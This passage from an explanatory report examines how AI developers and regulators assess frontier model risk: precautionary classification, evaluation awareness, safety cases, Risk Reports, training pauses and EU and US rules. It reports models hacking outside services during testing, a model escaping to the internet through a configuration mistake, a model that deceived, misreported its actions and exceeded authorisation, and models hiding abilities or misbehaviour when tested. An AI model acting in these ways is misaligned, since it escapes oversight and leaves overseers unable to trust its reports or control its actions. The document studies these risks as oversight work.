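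The new safeguards were fairly narrow. Software called a classifier scanned users' requests and the model's answers in real time and at first blocked only material about biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to stop long, repeated assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. These included limits on how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief copying the weights, which are a large file, would probably be noticed.

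Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them, but in practice they became permanent. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 2026, the company promises to maintain or improve them.

### OpenAI's classifications for biology and hacking

OpenAI also took a precautionary approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology abilities, and did the same for hacking a year later. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Although it had not finished testing or formally classified the model, OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and added monitoring for risky actions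 and signs of misalignment.

This time, more tests soon resolved the doubt. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic, by contrast, still reported ambiguity about biological risk nine months after releasing Opus 4. The difference probably comes more from the subject than from the companies. Testers can let a model attack a copy of real software and see whether it gets in, but they can't let volunteers finish a biological weapon, so they have to infer the danger from written plans and harmless substitutes.

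### Burden of proof and its cost

Under precautionary classification, a developer adds safeguards when the evidence is too weak to show whether a model is dangerous. Under an ordinary rule, the developer adds them only after somebody shows that it is. The precautionary rule removes an incentive to test badly, because a developer can no longer avoid safeguards by running tests too poor to find a dangerous ability.

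But the reversal is only partial. Russell's burden of proof would prevent the release of a model whose safety is in doubt, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it applied the new safeguards. The developer still has to have suitable safeguards available and show that they work. Anthropic could move Opus 4 up a level because it had spent months building the safeguards for that level, but no developer can prepare in this way for a danger nobody has thought of.

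How much doubt should trigger extra safeguards depends on their cost and the harm they would prevent. Suppose they would cost $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the model has the dangerous ability (both figures are invented). They are then worth buying if the chance that it has the ability is above 1%, so waiting until the model has "probably" crossed the threshold would set the bar far too high. But "we cannot rule it out" could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance, and neither company published a figure. A developer that classifies a model this way should give at least a rough range, so that others can see how cautious its rule is.

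The burden of these precautions has so far been bearable. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, such as those from biologists, and Anthropic created exemptions for organisations it had vetted. Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate, and later judged the overall burden on the company reasonable. The burden on OpenAI was greater. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Besides holding back its largest training run, the company paused two weeks of training for deployment, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, says staff can't continue their work until the training runs meet the new requirements, however long that takes.

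Acting before a risk can be measured also has a political drawback, because a company can reasonably restrict its own model on a suspicion but will struggle to convince a competitor to do the same. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it adopted safeguards as a precaution, without that evidence, and said that internal uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

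The default also becomes harder to apply when every new model falls in the ambiguous zone. Anthropic had another threshold for models able to automate the work of its junior researchers. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, Anthropic took the lighter precaution of publishing a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, similar to what crossing the threshold would have required.

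Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to act as though a threshold had been passed. It now recommends that, for each dangerous ability, developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. This still puts the burden of proof on the developer and allows for evidence that no fixed test would capture. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic can't commit to following it alone. The old rule was cruder, but outsiders could more easily tell whether the company had kept it.

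### Why a test gives a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail only because the testers prompted it badly, gave it too few attempts or left out a tool that a real attacker would have. Collman and colleagues therefore describe test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities and criticise companies for treating them as an upper bound.

The number of attempts alone makes a large difference to whether a model succeeds. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs only one success. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. It believed the risk of substantially underestimating the model's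 capabilities was low.

Testers try to raise the lower bound on a model's capabilities by removing its safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. But on one of the virology tasks, the finished versions of Anthropic's models scored higher than the versions without safeguards, so testing only the latter can understate the risk. Anthropic responded by testing versions from several stages of training and giving decision-makers all the scores. That is a good practice, but a model may still be capable of more than the best score testers happened to get.

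The bound applies to the task in the test, which may be easier than the real task. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 22.1%. Every recent Claude model scored higher, including Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged well below the threshold. These scores showed that the models could answer the questions, but they were much weaker evidence about whether the models could help somebody grow a virus.

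### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results. A model may hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, or hide a tendency by behaving well. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic declined to guarantee that it could keep making a strong case against sabotage by its models, because the technology may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

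Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one (all invented figures). The testers will see harm in only 0.2% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. In general, if the model recognises a share r of the tests, then:

true rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − r)

If a model recognizes 99% of tests as tests and behaves safely in those, its true failure rate is a hundred times the measured one. If it recognizes every test, testers see no failures, whatever the true rate is. Running more tests doesn't help then, because the 3/n bound on the failure rate describes only how the model behaves in tests.

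A developer could correct its test results if it knew r, the share of tests that the model recognises, but r is hard to measure. Some models write that they suspect a test, but counting these cases gives only a minimum for r, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. The correction also assumes that the model behaves the same in an unrecognised test as in real use. Replaying real conversations probably makes tests harder to recognise, though a poorly simulated tool could still reveal that a conversation is a test.

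Collman and colleagues also worry that a dangerous ability may be detectable only for a short period before models learn to hide it, and that for some abilities there may be no such period. Researchers who caught a model behaving badly have sometimes found it trying to conceal the behaviour.

The problem gets worse if companies use AI to assess AI. Anthropic expects its models may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and recommends that developers who rely on models this way carefully consider whether the models have manipulated key evidence. A safety case for such a model needs some support that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as limits on what it can access and monitoring by systems it can't influence.

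### Recording doubt in a safety case

A safety case can include risks that nobody can measure, provided it is explicit about the uncertainty. Besides listing assumptions and defeaters, the writer can state how much confidence each claim deserves. For example, an argument that Opus 4 posed little danger would have assumed that practical laboratory skill, which people learn by doing, remains a serious barrier for novices. The defeater is that this skill may not be a serious barrier. Most of the experts Anthropic surveyed thought it was important, but some suspected that people overstate how much of a barrier it is.

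Barrett and colleagues explain confidence by comparison with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun all day, and past forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, the prediction deserves 95% confidence. Similarly, "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" is a claim about the world, and confidence describes how far to trust the argument for it. A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less, for example by claiming only that the chance of losses above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage.

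To see what confidence requires in practice, they took a small fragment of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, with just seven components. The fragment's conclusion holds only if all seven do. If each deserves 99.3% confidence and they are independent, the whole deserves:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If an argument depends on seven independent components, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole falls to about 70%. Another method is to add up the doubts about each component, which gives a total doubt of 4.9% (7 × 0.7%) in the first case and 35% in the second. This method doesn't require the components to be independent, but it is more pessimistic because it assumes that no two fail together. A complete safety case has many more than seven components, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach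 such high confidence in all of them. Separate arguments for the same claim might help, because the claim could survive the failure of one.

They also tried to put probabilities on the defeaters. Fifty copies of a small OpenAI model estimated how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold, then saw a summary of the answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. Seven of the eight were estimated at between 62% and 73%, including the possibility that attacks develop faster than monitoring can catch them. The eighth, that models scheme to get round the testers' training, was estimated at 19%. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers repeated the exercise, which they count as an advantage. But copies of one model share the same biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

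The search for defeaters is more valuable than these figures. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, first by the team writing the case, then by uninvolved colleagues, and finally by outsiders. After each round, the team changes the system or the argument. It may record a remaining doubt as residual only if that doubt is minor. For dangers nobody can foresee, their checklist has the developer admit the limits of its evidence and set up a monitoring plan.

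The developer could also estimate how many defeaters the critics have missed. Suppose two groups work separately, one finding 20 serious defeaters and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. The second group found half of the defeaters on the first group's list, which suggests that it found about half of all the defeaters, so there are roughly 30 in total. Together the groups found 25, so about five are probably still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is likely to be too low, because a danger that is hard for one group to imagine is usually hard for the other too. Even so, if the two lists had almost nothing in common, that would be strong evidence that many defeaters remain undiscovered.

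## When AI companies assess risk

AI companies monitor their models all the time, but they judge whether the overall risk is acceptable only at certain points. The trigger can be a release, a date or a stage of training, and many companies use more than one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. The choice of trigger affects how long a new danger can go unexamined, and often who has to approve the result.

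### Assessments triggered by a release

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have traditionally tied their main assessments to release. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company can't make it generally available until an internal governance body has judged the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. This partly answers the complaint by Collman and colleagues that the company worried mainly about outsiders.

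OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections and how well they work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group consists of company leaders. OpenAI's top management can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model rated High needs safeguards only before deployment, but one rated Critical needs them before OpenAI can develop it further, even if the company never plans to release it.

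At both companies, the people who decide on a release work for the business that would earn money from it. An offshore operator needs the regulator's acceptance before starting up a platform, but these frameworks don't require acceptance from anyone outside the company. They also set the order of steps but not how long an assessment should take. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for evaluations that had previously taken months.

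A release trigger also depends on what the company calls a release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, the document that summarises a model's tests and limits, until 16 April. Google said that the model was "experimental" and that the company had already tested it for safety. The testing may well have come before the release even though the card came after it, but for three weeks people outside Google could use the model without being able to check how Google had assessed it.

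OpenAI has had similar lapses. In April 2025 it promised to continue publishing its findings with each frontier release, and listed deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web searches, among the releases for which it had done so. But it had published the system card for deep research about three weeks after the launch. Also in April, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. "Experimental" and "frontier" are labels that companies apply to their own products. A rule that applied as soon as anyone outside the company got access would be harder to avoid.

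Outsiders have mostly graded what companies promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. These scores are useful for comparing commitments, but a company could score well and still publish its model cards three weeks late.

Risk assessments triggered by a model's release can also miss later updates. OpenAI increasingly improves its models without retraining them from scratch, so a model can change considerably under the same name. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a plan to keep pace with these changes by using automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automated tests are good at finding a known weakness that has returned but less likely to find a new one.

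The largest gap is internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with its legal duties in mind, covers externally deployed models but includes internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

Internal use can reveal a great deal, however. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, and then restored limited access. The company counts this as a success for iterative deployment, which is partly fair because it could withdraw the model before any customer had it. But a release assessment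 based on the old tests could have passed the model.

### Why Anthropic moved to fixed dates

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to run comprehensive tests every three months, or sooner if a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently the training uses it. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days late. It also found that the schedule led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months.

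Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, changed much more. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need, because it found such lists too rigid. Without them, more depends on the company's argument for each model, which it presents in a new kind of document called a Risk Report.

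Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It still publishes system cards for new models, but a release doesn't trigger a Risk Report. Each report covers every model in public use on a chosen "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that the company has determined pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these include any internal model that does large-scale research entirely on its own.

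The required contents follow the order of a standard risk assessment. Anthropic has to explain how it chose which threats to assess, then specify those threats, present the evidence about each model, describe the safeguards, analyse the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also review any safeguards that departed from their description in the previous report, and assess whether its decisions to deploy internal models since then still seem reasonable.

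Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require Risk Reports to include numerical estimates of risk. When Anthropic introduced that version, it said the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In practice, it has rated risks with phrases such as "very low" and "low", which can't be added together.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. This exception is sensible because executives under commercial pressure will find it attractive to argue that their competitors are just as dangerous.

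Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after the executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

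### Off-cycle analyses and the 30-day rule

If Anthropic published risk analyses only in its scheduled reports, a dangerous new model could operate for up to six months before an analysis of it appeared. Anthropic therefore has two rules for the time between reports. If it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks at the same time. If it uses the new model only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

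The 30 days run from the determination rather than from the first day of internal use, and the policy sets no deadline for making the determination. Suppose staff started using a riskier model on 16 July and the company recognised the extra risk on 1 October. It would have until 31 October to publish, 15 weeks after staff started using the model. Counting the 30 days from the first day of internal use would prevent such a long delay, but the company would sometimes have to publish before it had learned much from that use.

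In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents, calls version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He points out that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so the policy depends on trust. Anthropic revised it four times between April and July 2026. But the publication schedule constrains Anthropic more than the rest of the policy does, because anyone can see whether a report appeared within six months of the last one.

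### The first two Risk Reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. In May, METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate AI research. METR found that Anthropic had overlooked an intermediate danger, that AI could accelerate research substantially, and so contribute to catastrophe, well before it could do all of the research itself. METR was also wary of the survey evidence, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

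By then the report was already out of date. It did not cover models more capable than Opus 4.6, and in April Anthropic had a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview. METR said its review did not apply to that model. A careful outside review takes months, and in 2026 that was long enough for the company to have a newer model.

The 186-page second report appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four threat ratings had worsened, though neither rose above "low". Misalignment in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". Automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in that rating because the models had reached the top of its best tests, which could no longer measure further improvement.

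The most important disclosure was that classifiers Anthropic thought were blocking help with biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The lapse began in May 2025, the month Anthropic introduced its strongest protections. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, gives figures of about 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million conversations. A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had turned off both blocking and logging, so the monitoring systems had nothing to detect.

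After finding the problem in April 2026, Anthropic had another Claude model screen the conversations. The screening flagged 1,197, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no clear malicious use. It rightly concluded that other problems it didn't know about were more likely than it had thought.

The February report omitted this because nobody had listed the rating platforms as a place where the risk could arise. The mistake was in identifying risks, which is the first step of a risk assessment and the one that takes the least effort, so a better estimate of how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks would not have helped.

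The August disclosure is good evidence that retrospective reports are useful. A system card for a new model gives a company little reason to revisit the safeguards on an old one, whereas a Risk Report must cover departures from the practices described in the previous report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been sceptical of periodic reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. However, reporting on a schedule can delay disclosure. Anthropic found the gap in April but did not tell the public until August.

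Anthropic also published a critique of the August report by its own model Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents. Mythos 5 rated the report mostly candid but wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but publishing criticism that embarrasses the company still helps readers, who would otherwise not know that anything was missing.

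### Anthropic's automated research threshold

The August report's conclusion about AI research held for less than three months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", which means that the company observes or expects progress at double the previous rate and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change.

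Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because research can run into other limits. Anthropic rewrote the definition in April to make this clear, revised it again in July, and admitted that the threshold had been hard to apply.

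Anthropic thought in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies give it access to their models and credits for using them.

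METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff using the best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. The distance between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to base the threshold on what staff believe about their own speed. Three unreleased models were behind the acceleration:

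| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | Coverage of the second Risk Report ends |
| July | Training of "Model 2" finishes |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report, with automated research rated "low" |
| August–September | Training of "Model 3" finishes |
| September–October | Training of "Model 4" finishes |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate that progress has roughly doubled |
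| 10 November | Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold |
| 14 February 2027 | Latest date for the third Risk Report |

At least two of the three models finished training after the period the report covered. Until the next report, the public would depend on the 30-day rule or an outside investigation like METR's to learn about them.

METR also reviewed the August report itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. In November METR added that the report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. These judgements are compatible, because a company can underestimate how fast a danger is growing while the danger is still small. But a "low" rating that has to last until February depends on the accuracy of that growth forecast.

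Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

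The policy treats acceleration the company expects the same as acceleration it observes. This is unusual, because most capability thresholds take effect once a test shows that a model can do something or, under precautionary classification, once tests can't rule it out. It is also valuable, because the company has to act on a forecast, before the danger has fully arrived. The announcement also makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted reports on such models. And if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would have to delay its own until it could make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained.

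Outsiders can rarely check a forecast. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details would help other companies go faster. In his full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report on how the company measures up to its own policy. The argument for secrecy is reasonable, but it applies most strongly when progress is fastest, which is also when outsiders most need the evidence.

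METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment, on a single schedule, of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. With a shared window, no company can pick a date that suits it, and readers can compare the companies at the same moment, but the companies have to agree to take part.

### OpenAI's pauses during training

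A risk assessment at release comes too late if a model can do damage during training or testing. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a controlled test environment, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services.

OpenAI's framework had a rule for models still in development, but it applied only to those rated Critical. The company concluded on 7 August, after the attack, that Astra might have reached that level. A rule that applies only after someone has recognised an extreme ability gives no protection if a model causes harm before anyone has rated it.

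After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week training pause mentioned earlier applied to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The largest run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs provided evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

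OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so when the largest run may start after the pause depends on results rather than a date. It did not publish how much evidence would be enough. The company also introduced a much faster assessment. If the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This places the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Russell wants for whole models, but the rule applies to one activity at a time.

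The pause didn't solve the problem. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration mistake and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. An emergency stop is valuable, but someone must first notice that something is wrong.

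### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents full safety cases as an aspiration. The company doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

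The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the main proposals: developers should clean up the training tasks so that a model doesn't learn to cheat, isolate the model from outside systems, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor the model closely enough to pause a run before it causes harm.

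To address evaluation awareness, OpenAI proposes that developers track how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which they would block the run. By the formula given earlier, a 50% limit would mean that the true rate of misbehaviour was at most twice the measured rate. Because models don't always reveal that they have recognised a test, a developer would need to set the limit well below the level it could tolerate.

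This proposal moves OpenAI closer to the safety case that Feakins and colleagues want, one that starts during development. But it begins when reinforcement learning starts, which is fairly late. By then, a company has normally chosen the architecture and trained the model on most of its data, so it has already made two of the decisions that an early safety case could influence most. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment.

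OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and reviewers look for different things at each stage. During research, when the company knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, it can reach more systems, and its alignment matters more.

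The stages resemble the hold points at British nuclear sites, except that no regulator has to give permission to continue. At OpenAI, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, the company's most senior safety group, "may" review them, so the company can choose which ones to send to the group. A stronger rule would list decisions the group must always review, such as the first internal use of a model more capable than any before it.

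### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day that it proposed safety cases for training, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that the confirmation followed a Wall Street Journal report. In OpenAI's tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking for instructions.

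OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that a company's own review can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, and had a developer conference coming up. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as acknowledging that safety and alignment involve "a trade-off". The reasons she gave concerned the model's behavior rather than whether it had crossed a capability threshold, so a review that looked only for dangerous abilities could have missed the problems.

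It is harder to tell how strict the standard was. Jain described it in words, as staying within scope and authorisation and communicating honestly with the user about the work. If a later model passes, outsiders won't know whether the model improved or OpenAI relaxed the standard. They could compare the decisions if OpenAI published a limit, such as the largest acceptable share of tasks in which a model misreports its own actions.

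If companies publish assessments only at release, a company that withholds a model never has to publish a system card for it, even if its own staff keep using it. The public may then know least about the models that did worst in testing. Anthropic's rules partly cover this case, because an internal model that poses significantly greater risks triggers an analysis within 30 days, even if the company never releases it.

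OpenAI now counts safety cases among the processes it has introduced. It has published the September guidelines for writing them and the November account of the stages at which it reviews its models, but neither contains a completed safety case for a particular training run. Critics can therefore argue about the procedure but can't check a case for missing hazards or weak assumptions, as they could with the 186 pages that Anthropic published in August.

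## What laws and codes require before release

None of the main European or American laws on advanced AI requires a developer to state the probability of a catastrophe before it releases a model. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce their risks, and under its code of practice they must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. California requires developers to publish how they assess risk and a summary of the results, and New York and Illinois will require much the same from January 2027. The US federal government has a voluntary scheme for examining models before release, although in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw two models.

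| Rule | What the developer must specify | Are numbers required? | By when | If it doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Risks, scenarios, acceptance criteria and reasons for going ahead | Partly: capability levels must be measurable, but a risk estimate can be a word | Before the model goes on the market | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
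| California's SB 53 | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and a summary of the results | No | At or before deployment | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, "in detail" | No | At or before deployment | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | No | Before deployment | Civil penalties |
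| US federal framework | Nothing the government has made public | Not public | Access up to 30 days before release | No formal penalty |

### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk.

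The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute hosts online, contains most of the detail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the objectives in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition.

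Measure 4.1 of the code, on risk acceptance criteria, requires a company's safety framework to describe and justify how the company will decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The framework must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. That estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The code requires less precision in estimates of the risk itself, which can be as plain as "moderate".

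The deadlines mostly require a company to set its criteria before it has test results. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the training threshold. It then has four weeks to confirm its framework, and must always do so at least two weeks before launch. A developer that learned on 1 March that its first such model would pass the threshold would have to notify the Commission by 15 March and confirm the framework by 12 April, even if it planned to launch in the autumn. This makes it harder to choose a limit that the finished model already meets. But the company picks its own tiers and can revise them later if it records the change and gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, access to the new version within five business days.

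Companies must also apply a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that somebody circumvents or deactivates. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, for example, were off on its rating platforms for eleven months. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so two companies could choose very different margins and both argue that they had complied.

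Ziosi and colleagues complain that developers accept risks one at a time. The code addresses this by requiring a judgment of the overall risk, but that is hard to make from estimates given in words, and the code doesn't explain how to combine them.

### Risks without a measurable tier

If capability tiers don't suit a risk, a company may define "other appropriate" acceptance criteria. The code gives no examples. For a harm that builds up over months of conversation, such as a user's worsening mental illness, a company might set a limit on serious incidents and name an executive to accept the risk below that limit.

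This exception does not apply to the four risks the code lists by name: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory needs measurable tiers for all of them, whatever the state of the science. A signatory that left persuasion out of its framework, as OpenAI did, or put off commitments about it, as Anthropic did, would therefore not meet the code for a model on the European market.

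Without a valid test of mass persuasion, a company required to set a tier for manipulation will probably define it by something like the essay test, and a model could stay below that tier and still be dangerous. A poor tier is still better than none, because the company has to publish or submit a reason for it that others can challenge, and the safety margin is supposed to cover the weakness of the test.

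The risk of loss of control is harder to measure. The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities and may also refer to its propensities, or what it tends to do. A company could measure whether a model is able to disable its monitoring, but whether it would do so matters more, and measurements of that can be worthless if the model recognises that it is being tested.

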